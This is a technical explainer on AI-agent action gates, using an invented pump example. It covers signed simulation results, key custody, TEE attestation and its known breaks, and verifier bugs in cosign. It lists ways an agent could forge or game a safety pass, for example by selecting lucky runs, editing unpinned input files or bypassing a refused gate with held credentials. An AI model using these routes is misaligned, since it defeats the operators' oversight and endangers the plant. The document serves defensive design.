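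The format would fit the pump example quite well. The verifier would be the site's policy evaluator, the subject would be the request file, the resource would be the pump, and the policy would be the limits file. The list of input attestations would include the digest of the simulator's signed record, so an auditor could trace the decision to its evidence. SLSA also requires the recipient to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier. For instance, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's deployment service. The pump site could use the same rule to reject records that claim to come from the plant's simulator but are signed with a test laboratory's key.

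However, several of these protections are optional. The format requires the policy's address but only recommends its digest. A verifier may leave out the input attestations, but if it lists any, it must list all the ones it used. Version 1.0 of the format required the time of verification, according to SLSA's older text, but version 1.1 made it optional.

| What the pump record needs | in-toto test result | SLSA summary |
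|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Digest of the subject | Digest of the subject, plus the resource |
| Simulator and limits | Configuration entries, digest not required | Verifier version optional, policy digest recommended |
| Measured values | None | None |
| Starting state | None | None |
| Time of the check | None | Optional |
| Expiry and one-time number | None | None |

Most of the gaps have a good reason. A software package that passed its tests yesterday is byte for byte the same package somebody installs today, so the result can stay useful for years and thousands of people may rely on it. The request to raise pump P1 to 5.5 bar also has the same digest as yesterday, but its effect depends on a relief line that somebody has since shut. The subject's digest identifies only the request and doesn't cover the state of the plant.

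SLSA allows extensions, so a site could try to add the missing fields. But to keep software compatible, SLSA also requires recipients to ignore any field they do not recognise. An older gate would therefore skip an expiry time added to the summary and fail open, accepting the pass even after it had expired.

Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* explains that a gate can either reuse a predicate type from in-toto's register or define its own. Defining a new type is safer, because a gate that does not support a "simulation-result" type has no rule for accepting one, and a gate that supports it also has a rule to check the expiry. The developers of autogov used this method for a format that records code reviews. A new version began to fill in a field that older verifiers would have wrongly treated as proof of an unbroken review history, so the developers gave the format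 a new type label, which those verifiers do not accept. The new verifier treats the history as incomplete unless the record states that it is complete.

### The Trust Certificate

The in-toto and SLSA formats describe software in general. The Trust Certificate that Tuan and Sanyal proposed in June 2026 is specifically for AI agents. It has six parts:

*C* = ⟨*E*, *S*, *R*, *V*, *t*, *sig*⟩

*E* is the agent's "operational envelope", which sets out the actions it may take, the subjects it may reason about, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. *S* is the set of test scenarios, and *R* is the result of each one, including the evaluation by the language model judge. *V* is the verdict, *t* the time and *sig* the signature. The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passed, with thresholds at 0.95 and 0.80.

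Unlike SLSA's summary, the certificate includes the separate results, which readers need because the verdict is based on an average. Suppose the pump site applied the same thresholds to its simulations. One failure in four runs would give a pass rate of 75% and a verdict of Rejected. If there were 20 scenarios and only the night run failed, the rate would be exactly 95% and the verdict would be Approved, even though the results included a peak of 9.1 bar. An average may suit a test of an office assistant's general competence, but where a single failure can burst a pipe, any failed run has to lead to rejection.

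Tuan and Sanyal set four requirements for a valid certificate:

1. *Completeness*: the scenarios must test at least 95% of the regulatory requirements that apply. This is separate from the pass rate, since an agent could pass every scenario in a set that ignores half the rules.
2. *Freshness*: the certificate must be no older than a fixed maximum age. Expiry, or a change to the agent's code or to the ontology (the formal description of the industry and its rules), forces a new verification.
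3. *Version binding*: the signature ties the certificate to one code hash, model version and ontology version.
4. *Non-transferability*: a certificate for one agent is never valid for another.

Of these four, completeness corresponds to the scenario-set digest in the pump record, freshness to the expiry time, and the other two to the agent digest. Tuan and Sanyal present all four as design requirements, and their study tested none of them. The study's best method of generating scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on average, about half of what completeness demands. The deployment gate, also only a proposed design, would enforce the verdict in production and skip the check in development and staging. A company that built it would therefore have to stop the agent from changing the setting that identifies a system as production, development or staging.

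The design would still have two gaps even if it worked as described. Version binding covers the agent's tools only if they are part of the hashed code, so the agent in Zhou's example could acquire its web browser and keep its certificate. Freshness depends only on the certificate's age and on changes to the agent or the rules, so the certificate would stay valid after a change in the plant itself, such as a relief line closing an hour after certification.

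## Who signs the result, and how the signer knows the check ran

A result record can list the simulator's digest, the site's limit and the peak pressure, but each field is a claim by whoever filled it in. If the agent fills them in, signing the record doesn't make them any more trustworthy. A site therefore has to decide who holds the signing key and what the signer must see before signing.

### Keeping the key and the record away from the agent

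In the invented pump example, the simplest mistake is to leave the private key where the agent can read it, such as in a settings file on the agent's machine. Moving the key to a separate signing service does not help if the service accepts finished records, because its signature then shows only that somebody submitted a claim.

The service should instead accept requests to run a check. The agent sends "raise P1 to 5.5 bar". The service runs the simulation, takes the peak and the verdict from the simulator's output, writes the record and signs it. The agent now controls only the description of the action. But if the service pastes the agent's text into a template, the agent can supply a pump "name" that ends the name field early and adds a verdict field. The service should therefore parse the request as data, confirm that the pump exists and rewrite the description in canonical form.

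Some signers cannot run the check themselves, for instance because it needs a supercomputer. They can still collect the output from an account the agent cannot write to and recompute the peak, which is close to what Metere asks of sites. This confirms that the numbers match the output, but the signer still relies on someone else to establish which program and input produced it.

The same separation applies to the credentials that operate the pump, which belong with the executor.

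### Where the signing key lives

Once the key is out of the agent's reach, an intruder has to attack the signer. The signing arrangement determines how hard that is and how the site recovers afterwards. A site can combine several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What an intruder must control to forge a pass | How the site withdraws a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checking service, key stored as a file | The service's machine, or a copy of the key | Remove the public key from every gate's list |
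| Key in a hardware device | A program whose signing requests the device accepts | As above, though a thief must take the device itself |
| Short-lived certificate | The simulator's machine, its identity, or the authority that issues certificates | Stop renewal and wait for the certificate to expire, or block it at once |
| Two signatures required out of three | Two signers, or an input that all three share | Remove one signer's key while the other two carry on |

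When a key is removed from the list, every gate has to receive the change, and an intruder may block the message. A gate should therefore refuse all records once its list is older than a set limit. It should also refuse every record signed with a withdrawn key, whatever its date, since a thief can write any date. This causes little disruption at the pump site because each pass lasts only five minutes. But an auditor who relies on last year's records needs separate evidence of when each signature existed, such as an entry in a log the thief could not alter.

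A hardware security module generates a private key internally and signs on request without releasing it. An intruder who takes over the checking service cannot copy the key, but can have the device sign false passes until somebody cuts off access. The intruder can also have it sign passes with future dates, but these will fail if the gate requires every record to contain an unpredictable number that it chose for that request.

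With short-lived certificates, the simulator creates a new key pair every hour or so. An issuing authority checks which program is requesting the certificate, for instance by its account and the machine it runs on, and signs a certificate linking the new public key to the name "pressure simulator". The gate accepts a certificate from the authority if the name is correct and the certificate has not expired. A stolen key therefore stops working when its certificate expires, even if nobody notices the theft. The identity check is the weak point, because if the agent can run a program under the simulator's account, it can get its own certificate, and an intruder who stays on the simulator's machine can keep renewing. The authority's own key lasts for years, so it is a good candidate for storage in a hardware device.

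Requiring several signers protects the gate only to the extent that they work independently. If the second signer countersigns the first one's record without running the check, an intruder needs to control only the first. If the signers all run the simulation but read the same limits file, one edit to that file corrupts every run. Some schemes split a single key into shares so that any two holders can together produce one ordinary signature. Both holders must sign the same bytes, which is difficult because untampered simulators on different machines may report slightly different results, such as 9.10 and 9.11 bar. It is easier for the gate to accept separate records and require two passes for the same action.

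### Remote attestation, step by step

A protected key does not show which program used it. If an intruder replaces the simulator with a program that always returns PASS and changes nothing else, the signatures remain valid. Remote attestation is meant to expose this substitution by having the hardware report which program it loaded.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the standard vocabulary. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* judges that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's conclusion to make a decision. In the pump example, the attester is the machine that runs the simulator and the relying party is the gate. The verifier may be a separate service or part of the gate. The process runs as follows:

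1. The site's maintainers build the simulator and give the verifier its digest, called a *reference value*. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key inside the chip, usually with a certificate. This is an *endorsement*.
2. When the machine loads the simulator, a protected component hashes the program before it starts. The hash is the *measurement*.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The signature can also cover data from the simulator, such as the digest of a result. The signed package is the *evidence*.
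4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the reference value, and applies any other rules, such as a minimum firmware version. It then issues an *attestation result*.
5. The gate checks that the attestation result comes from a verifier it trusts and applies its own policy.

The substitute simulator fails at step 4 because its measurement does not match. The component that takes the measurement has to be trustworthy too, so computers usually measure in layers. Permanent code in the chip measures the program that starts the machine, which measures the operating system, which can measure the simulator. Each layer takes its measurement before the next one runs. A Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, is not enough on its own because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it does not collect measurements. Another component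 has to supply them, so the chip is in the same position as a signing service that accepts finished records.

The extra data in step 3 connects the attestation to a particular result. Without it, the evidence shows that the right simulator is on the machine but not that this PASS came from it. The simulator can include each result's digest in the extra data, which requires a new attestation every time. Or it can create a key pair after it starts, include the public key in one attestation, and sign its results with the private key. The gate then accepts the public key as belonging to the measured program.

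The messages commonly take one of two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains the attestation result and presents it to the relying party, here the gate. The gate can then keep working for a while if the verifier is unreachable, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued the result. In the "background-check" model, the gate receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, so it needs the verifier for every decision and must refuse the action if the verifier does not respond.

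*RFC 9334* includes the control of dangerous physical equipment among its uses, with the device or application that sends the command as the attester. For an AI agent, that would mean attesting the agent's own program, which would help the pump site confirm that nobody had replaced the agent. But the site needs an attestation of the simulator to know that the check ran.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

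An intruder who controls the operating system could let the hardware measure the right simulator and then alter the simulator's memory while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor, is designed to prevent that. It can also sign a statement about the code it runs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs appeal commercially because they separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

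*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run its customers' virtual machines. A separate processor on the chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the report. The memory controller encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects attempts to swap pages of memory or replay old ones. The hypervisor can still stop the machine at any time. If it does, no result arrives, and a gate that fails closed refuses the action.

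The report identifies the code that was loaded at the start. If someone built a backdoor into the simulator before the site recorded its digest, the measurement will still match. The initial measurement doesn't cover files that the simulator reads later, such as the limits file in the pump example, so the simulator has to hash each one and include the digest in the attested data.

### Attestable Audits

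Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied these ideas to safety tests of AI models. A developer may not want to show an auditor the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The auditor may not want to show the developer the test questions, since a developer who has them can prepare the model for the test. Each party therefore sends its material, encrypted, into a TEE. The protocol, published in June 2025, has three steps:

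1. *Preparation*, which is optional. A TEE receives the full model and makes a smaller copy that stores the weights less precisely, a process called quantisation. It attests to the hashes of both versions.
2. *Audit*. A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it, so the two parties can check the software before they upload anything. The TEE then runs the auditor's code on the model in a sandbox, which stops hostile code in either upload from tampering with earlier measurements. It publishes one overall result and an attestation in a public log.
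3. *Use*. Another TEE fetches the attestations, loads the model and shuts down if the hash is wrong. With each answer, the user receives an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The last step ties the result to the model that is actually answering, which a certificate alone cannot do. This prevents a developer from passing the audit with one model and then quietly serving another.

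According to the text, the audit's attestation binds the result, but in the printed algorithm it covers only the hashes of the model and the test. Software that followed the algorithm literally would leave the score unsigned, so someone could change it without invalidating the signature. The preparation step also allows an audit of the smaller copy to stand for the full model. The attestation proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

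The prototype ran a quantised version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic messages. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU) that ran the model at higher precision.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
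|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost of enclave inference as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. But by the paper's own prices, 21.7 is the cost ratio of an ordinary four-core CPU to the GPU, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

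Isolation itself accounts for little of the extra cost, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the unprotected program on four cores. Most of the rest comes from the enclave version needing a machine at twice the hourly price. A water-network simulation runs on ordinary processors, so the cost ratio of 2.2 is a better guide to what the pump site might pay, although the study timed only language models.

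For large models the GPU gap matters more, and the obvious remedy is a GPU with its own TEE. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production version on such hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build one. NVIDIA's release notes describe supported configurations for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including one that assigns a single GPU to each protected virtual machine and passes encrypted data between the two through a staging area.

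A GPU has its own TEE, separate from the processor's, and Intel notes that a customer would ordinarily need two attestation services to check both. Intel and Nvidia offer a combined service for some of their products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, concludes that the system protects bulk data but not always the information surrounding that data, and that its proprietary components still make independent analysis difficult.

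### When somebody extracts the hardware's key

The protocol in *Attestable Audits* is meant to work on Intel and AMD processors as well as on Nitro. It relies on encrypted memory to keep out an attacker with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, four months after the paper appeared, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that defeats this protection on recent Intel and AMD server processors.

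Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for any program on any computer, without a TEE. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker could extract a simulator's signing key from a TEE in the same way.

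According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at the highest trust level. A real forger would insert the measurement the verifier expects, so the verifier would see nothing unusual. The article also notes that the demonstrations against live services used non-production or test systems.

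The manufacturers do not think they have to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves an earlier statement to the same effect unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair its current processors with a microcode update. In December 2025, however, AMD released firmware fixes for another physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model.

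Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design distrusts whoever operates the hypervisor but, because of the exclusion, trusts whoever runs the data centre. For anyone who rents computing power, both are usually the same cloud company.

The pump site may be exposed to forged attestation reports even if its AI agent works only through software and cannot attach a device to a memory bus. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to forge reports on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host machine and the ability to change its firmware, which is difficult to get, but a remote intruder might manage it. The forged reports can claim any firmware version, so a verifier cannot rule out the attack by requiring the latest one. Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and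 the rest in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and issued a security brief.

How far a gate can rely on a TEE therefore depends on who owns the machine and where it is kept. If the pump site runs the simulator on its own server in a locked room, a physical attacker has to break in first, and the TEE is useful protection against an agent or intruder on the network. If the company that operates the agent also hosts the simulator, it has the opportunity to extract a key and possibly a reason to, so the gate should trust a valid attestation much less.

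The practical response is to accept only particular machines instead of every genuine chip. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways that some operators are adopting to do this, which are confirming that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility and listing individual processors in known locations. Intel similarly advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. The list also lets the site stop trusting one processor without rejecting the rest. But the evidence doesn't show whether an attestation key has been stolen, so the site has to learn of the theft some other way.

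Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on TEEs from different manufacturers. A gate that required both attestations would be safe unless an attacker broke both TEEs. This approach suits secret model weights poorly, because breaking either TEE reveals them. The pump simulation contains little secret information, so the main drawback for the site would be the extra computing and maintenance.

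### Outside institutions that sign the facts

Asad and colleagues observe that a TEE replaces trust in many parties with trust in one manufacturer. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) proposes the opposite approach, based on how institutions already control powerful professionals. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority.

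An AI agent would first declare its proposed action to a governance hub (the gate), which would reply with a random identifier and a list of facts to be confirmed. The agent then asks independent services, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles, to confirm those facts. Each oracle signs a statement containing the fact, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent takes the statements back to the hub, which checks that every required one is present, in date, signed with a registered key and tied to this request. A fixed policy then decides whether to permit the action, refusing by default. If the policy permits it, the hub either carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it, and records the decision in a log that outsiders can recheck.

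In the paper's software example, an agent wants to put a new program into service. The testing system signs a statement that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system signs one that two people approved the change and no comments remain open. A scanner signs one that it found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent handles all three statements but has no key to sign one itself. If a fact has to be computed, the agent may run approved code itself and submit either a TEE attestation or a mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware.

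Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but no measurements. Gathering several signatures takes time, so the method is better suited to rare, serious actions than to routine ones. The hub also remains a point of attack. An intruder who controls it cannot forge an oracle's signature but can carry out an action without one, and no one would notice the missing evidence until someone checked the log.

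Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a leaked key undermines every condition its oracle covers. This limit is serious even when several parties must sign. Suppose the pump site required three statements: the simulator's verdict, the control system's report of the relief line's position, and the maintenance office's confirmation that the pump is in service. If the last two are true, an intruder needs only the simulator's key to report a failing result of 9.1 bar as a PASS, because no other signer vouches for the pressure. To guard against a compromised simulator, the site would need a second organisation to run its own simulation of the same change and sign the result.

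## How the gate verifies a result before allowing the action

Even if the signer is trustworthy, the gate must check that the record supports the requested action. A valid signature is not enough, because the agent usually delivers the record and may also hold genuine records for other actions. The gate compares much of the record with *pinned* values, which are keys and digests that the site's maintainers gave the gate in advance and that the agent cannot change.

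### The procedure, step by step

For the invented pump example, the gate could work as follows:

1. Open the envelope, which holds the record, its type label and the signature. Refuse it if any part is missing, repeated or unreadable.
2. Find the signer's public key among the pinned keys, and check that this key may sign records of the type "simulation-result/v1".
3. Verify the signature over the exact bytes received, including the type label. Then parse the record, and refuse it if a required field is missing, a field appears twice or the gate does not recognise a field.
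4. Take the command that the executor is about to send, write it in canonical form, compute its digest and compare that with the `action` digest.
5. Compare the digests of the simulator, the limits file, the scenario set and any policy file with the pinned values.
6. Check that the pass is fresh, meaning that it has not expired, nobody has used it before and the plant is still in the state the simulation started from.
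7. Recompute the verdict by comparing the recorded peak with the gate's own copy of the 8.0 bar limit. The result and the record's verdict must both be PASS.
8. Allow the action only if all seven steps succeeded. In every other case, including a crash, a timeout or a missing record, refuse it.

The list of keys in step 2 must state what each key is for. SLSA's *Build*, which gives guidance on checking how software was built, suggests a table that links each signer to the highest security level the verifier will accept from it. In one example, a build service claims level 3 but the verifier trusts it only to level 2.

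In step 4, the digest must be computed from the command itself, not from the agent's description of it. In Wang's design, the program that sends the request rehashes the request's final contents just before the gate's check. Wang points out that the comparison is useless if the program then sends something else. The gate should therefore give the executor the same bytes that it hashed.

If a decision depends on several signed statements, they must also be consistent with one another. A valid simulation result for pump P1 and a valid confirmation that pump P2 is in service do not together authorise action on either pump. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) applies this rule to agents that pass authority along a chain. The sender of a request must match the identity of the current caller, the receiver must be the agent doing the checking, and the authorisation must match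 a hash in the accompanying evidence. An agent that finds a mismatch neither performs the operation nor forwards it, even if every signature is valid.

Step 7 repeats only the final comparison, so it can expose a false verdict but not a false peak. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that recomputes more, including the action description, policy snapshot and risk result, and compares them with the stored versions. Missing evidence and mismatches both count as failures.

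The gate's procedure is longer than the established one for signed verdicts on software. Checking an SLSA *verification summary* requires seven steps, which cover the signature, the artefact's digest, the record type, the match between verifier and key, the intended resource, the result and the security level. Checking any other field is optional. For the pump, the gate also needs the checks in steps 5 to 7 of its own procedure, because the plant's state changes and the gate has its own limit to enforce.

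### The six forged passes

| Forged pass in the pump example | Where the gate refuses it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: the agent writes PASS itself | Step 2 or 3 | The agent's own key is not on the list, and it cannot sign with the simulator's key |
| Altered: 9.1 bar becomes 7.1 | Step 3 | The signature does not match the edited bytes |
| Misapplied: a pass for 4.5 bar | Step 4 | The action digests differ |
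| Stale: yesterday's pass, with the relief line open | Step 6 | The pass has expired and the starting state has changed |
| Corrupted run: an edited limits file | Step 5 | The file's digest differs from the pinned one |
| Selected: one lucky run out of many | Nowhere | Every field is genuine |

The gate refuses the corrupted run at step 5 because the edited file's digest doesn't match the correct one the gate holds. Even without that check, the gate would catch this edit at step 7, because it has its own copy of the limit. But suppose the agent edits the file that describes the pipes, and the record has no digest for that file. The simulator then correctly computes a peak below 8.0 bar, but for a network that differs from the real one. The gate allows the action because the simulator and the limits file are unchanged and the verdict agrees with the peak. The maintainers therefore need to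 pin everything that can change the result, including software libraries and settings that the simulator reads from its environment.

Pinning does not catch the selected pass, because the approved simulator did compute a peak below 8.0 bar from the right files. The gate can refuse this pass only if it has information from outside the record, such as a list of the failed runs or random seeds it chose itself.

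None of the steps help if an intruder controls the signer's software. SLSA gives the same warning about its summaries and advises recipients to choose carefully which verifiers they trust.

### Who sets the expected values

Anyone who can change a pinned digest can make a corrupted run pass by changing the digest to match it. SLSA's build guidance describes several ways for a verifier to get its expected values, including trust on first use, where the verifier accepts the first version it receives and raises an alert if a later one differs. This is convenient for software packages but risky for the pump, because if an intruder tampered with the simulator before its first use, the verifier would pin the tampered version as genuine.

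The producer can also supply the values. SLSA recommends an authenticated channel for this and some protection against one person changing the values alone, such as requiring two people to agree. This approach suits the pump site better. The maintainers would publish a new digest whenever they updated the simulator or the limits file. If they forgot, the gate would refuse every pass from the new version, which would stop work but not endanger the pipes.

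The same guidance says a verifier should reject build parameters it does not recognise. Step 3 follows this rule rather than the looser one in SLSA's summary format, because an unrecognised field might contain a condition on the pass.

### When the gate has no answer

A gate that can only pass or reject a result must treat a broken disk the same as a failed simulation. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns the software that runs AI agents in repeated cycles, defines three verdicts. PASS means the gate read the material and the condition holds, REJECT means the condition does not hold, and INCAPACITY means the gate could not determine whether it holds. The gate may return INCAPACITY only if it was called incorrectly or if a file in a designated "anchor" set is missing or unreadable. Finding nothing to check counts as a result, so the gate returns REJECT if the agent's own output is empty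 or malformed.

In the pump example, the pump stays at 4.0 bar under either REJECT or INCAPACITY, but the distinction matters because a site may let an operator approve changes by hand when the gate is out of order. If a malformed record counted as an outage, the agent could make manual approval available at any time by sending one.

Hardware attestation can also be inconclusive. When the verifier asserts nothing, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) treats the appraisal as neither a pass nor a fail, so the gate has to refuse the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, adds a decision called DEFER, which suspends an action when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, until more information arrives or a person intervenes. A deferred pump request would then need a new simulation, since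 each pass lasts only five minutes.

It also helps if the gate reports which check failed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for vetting the servers that supply tools to agents, defines a separate machine-readable failure reason for each check. It distinguishes a missing signature, an unknown signer, an expired signer, a signer not approved for the claimed level and an invalid signature. At the pump site, an expired signer would suggest overdue maintenance, while an invalid signature would suggest a damaged record or tampering.

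### Faults in real verifiers

A verifier can have the right list of checks and still skip one because of a programming error. The most common faults have documented examples in cosign, the Sigstore command-line tool that verifies signatures and attestations for software.

A gate can fail by accepting any valid signature, whoever made it. Docker Scout's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* describes this fault in cosign's handling of an older "bundle" format, a file that carries a signature and the material for checking it. The bundle should contain a certificate that identifies the signer. If cosign could not read the contents as a certificate, it tried to read them as a bare public key and then skipped the checks on the signer's identity. An attacker could sign a file, put the matching public key in the bundle and get the result "Verified OK". The attacker's key replaced even a trusted key that the user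 had specified. In the pump example, a gate with this fault would accept a fabricated pass. The developers fixed the fault in versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5, and the newer bundle format was not affected.

A verifier may also fail to check what the signature refers to. Cosign can consult Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signing events, whose entries are themselves signed. It should also confirm that the entry matches the artefact, signature and key being verified. According to *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could build a bundle around an unrelated log entry and cosign would accept it. The attacker first had to compromise the signer's key or identity, and could then use the flaw for concealment, because the user could no longer audit the signing event. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 restored the check. According to GitLab's advisory database,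 the developers had fixed the problem once before and then reintroduced it while reorganising the code.

The most dangerous fault for a gate is to treat a missing record or an error as a pass. GitLab's *CVE-2022-35929* (2022) describes an early example. When a user asked cosign to verify an attestation of a particular type, it would report success even if none existed, as long as some other attestation had a valid signature. GitLab also records another fault from 2022, in which an invalid log entry led to immediate success.

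A related fault appeared in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, explains that cosign's `verify-blob-attestation` command could report "Verified OK" for a record that it could not parse, or for one of a different type than the user had requested. The type check mishandled errors in the older formats, and cosign skipped the check altogether for the newer format. The signature still had to be valid, so an attacker needed a genuinely signed record of some kind. An attacker could use one from the pump site's training exercises, because those records carry the verdict PASS under relaxed limits.

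The developers fixed the type check in versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3. For users who could not upgrade, the advisory recommended always setting `--check-claims=true`, which makes cosign check the record's contents as well as its signature. NVD's *CVE-2026-39395 Detail* (2026) classifies the fault as an improper check for unusual or exceptional conditions. The advisory rates it as medium severity, 4.3 out of 10, for the tool in general, but the fault could be much more serious at a gate that relied on the type label to separate exercises from safety checks.

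Wang's gate originally read the clock before waiting for exclusive access to its database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still count as valid. Wang found the error with a test that held the database until a pass had expired. He moved the clock reading to after the wait and repeated the experiments. The gate also denies the action if the database fails. If the failure comes after the database has marked the pass as used, the agent needs a new pass.

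Tests that use only genuine records would not have revealed any of these faults. A site should also test its gate with each kind of forged pass that the gate is supposed to refuse, with malformed records, and with no record at all. It should repeat these tests after every update, because an update can reintroduce a fault.

### Proof of Execution

The gate's procedure ends when it allows the action. It does not establish that the executor did only what the gate allowed, or that no other command reached the pump. *Proof of Execution*, which Rhodes and Kang of the company AlphaBitCore published in April 2026, deals with this by checking a signed record of an agent's whole run. It describes a run as three parts:

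*x* = (*C*, *T*, *R*)

*C* is the *contract*, which specifies the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, the capabilities the agent may use, the policy version, the period of validity and where to check whether the contract has been revoked. *T* is the *event stream*, a series of signed events that show what the agent did, what led to each step and which gateway decision allowed it. A separate recorder assigns each event's time and order. *R* is the *replay context*, which holds what a verifier needs to repeat the run, including the versions of the planner and tools, the random seeds and copies of outside inputs such as web responses.

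A validator first checks that the record is well formed, for instance that no event is its own ancestor. It then tests five conditions, called invariants:

- *I*₁: The run begins with a signed "allow" under a contract that is in force, and every action with an effect comes after it.
- *I*₂: Every action with an effect also has its own earlier "allow" from the gateway, and that decision covers the capability the agent used.
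- *I*₃: Nothing that follows from a "deny" changes anything.
- *I*₄: Each event contains the hash of the one before it and a valid recorder signature, and the sequence numbers always increase.
- *I*₅ₐ: The digest of each event's inputs and settings matches the replay context.

If all of these conditions hold, the gateway can sign a certificate for the run, which other software may require before it starts the next step. The certificate comes too late to prevent harmful actions in the run it describes. To prevent those, the gateway decides whether to allow each action before it happens.

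#### What the soundness result covers

The invariants concern the record, but what matters to the site is what happened. Rhodes and Kang therefore state five corresponding guarantees about the real run, such as that no refused action had a lasting effect. Their soundness theorem limits an attacker's chance of producing a record that passes validation while one of the guarantees is false. In simplified form:

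Adv ≤ negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. It becomes negligible as the security parameter λ, which reflects the strength of the cryptography, increases. The other three terms concern the installation:

- ε_tc is the probability that a real change has no event in the record.
- ε_dep is the probability that a step used an input nobody declared or captured.
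- ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock runs backwards.

Stronger cryptography does not reduce these three terms, and the paper does not estimate any of them. If a site could rule out unrecorded changes in only 999 runs out of 1,000, the bound could not fall below 0.1%, whatever signature scheme the site used. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder, so the bound contains no term for a stolen key. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the final step of the proof does little more than add up the ways the system can fail, and that the substance lies in the choice of assumptions. Listing the operational risks separately is still useful, because a site can then see which ones it has to control.

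The term for undeclared inputs corresponds to the edited pipe file in the pump example. *I*₅ₐ compares only the inputs the run declared, and no validator can detect from the record alone that the simulator read anything else.

#### Why only the executor may hold the credentials

Suppose the agent has the password for the pump controller. The gate refuses the change to 5.5 bar, and the agent then logs in and makes the change itself. The record shows a refusal followed by no effect, so all five invariants hold even though the pressure in the pipes peaks at 9.1 bar. The change would violate *I*₃ if it appeared in the record, but it leaves no event for the validator to examine.

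Rhodes and Kang prove that every change will have an earlier event in the record if four conditions hold:

1. Making a lasting change requires the executor's credentials.
2. Before each change, the executor sends an event to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

In the proof, any change has to go through the executor, which does not act until the recorder has confirmed the event. The proof's conditions are hard to meet in practice. At the pump site, they would have to hold for maintenance laptops, the manufacturer's remote access and any old account that somebody forgot to close, and a single leaked password would break them.

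Because the event is recorded before the change is made, the record may also contain a change that never happened if the executor crashes between the two steps. The same is true of Wang's gate, whose receipt shows only that the gate released a request, not that the request succeeded.

Errico similarly argues that a site should treat the software running an agent as potentially compromised, because the agent reads documents and tool outputs that may contain hostile instructions. The site should therefore enforce its rules where the agent's actions reach other systems. Tuan and Sanyal likewise plan to put their deployment gate in the underlying infrastructure, where application code cannot bypass it. Errico also recommends limiting each credential to a specific operation. If the pump's executor could change only the pressure of P1, an intruder who took it over could not open valves elsewhere.

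#### The prototype

The measurements in *Proof of Execution* are preliminary. They come from the developers' own prototype, running on one desktop-class computer, with 1,000 trials of each workload.

| Workload | Direct tool call | With Proof of Execution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step pipeline | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
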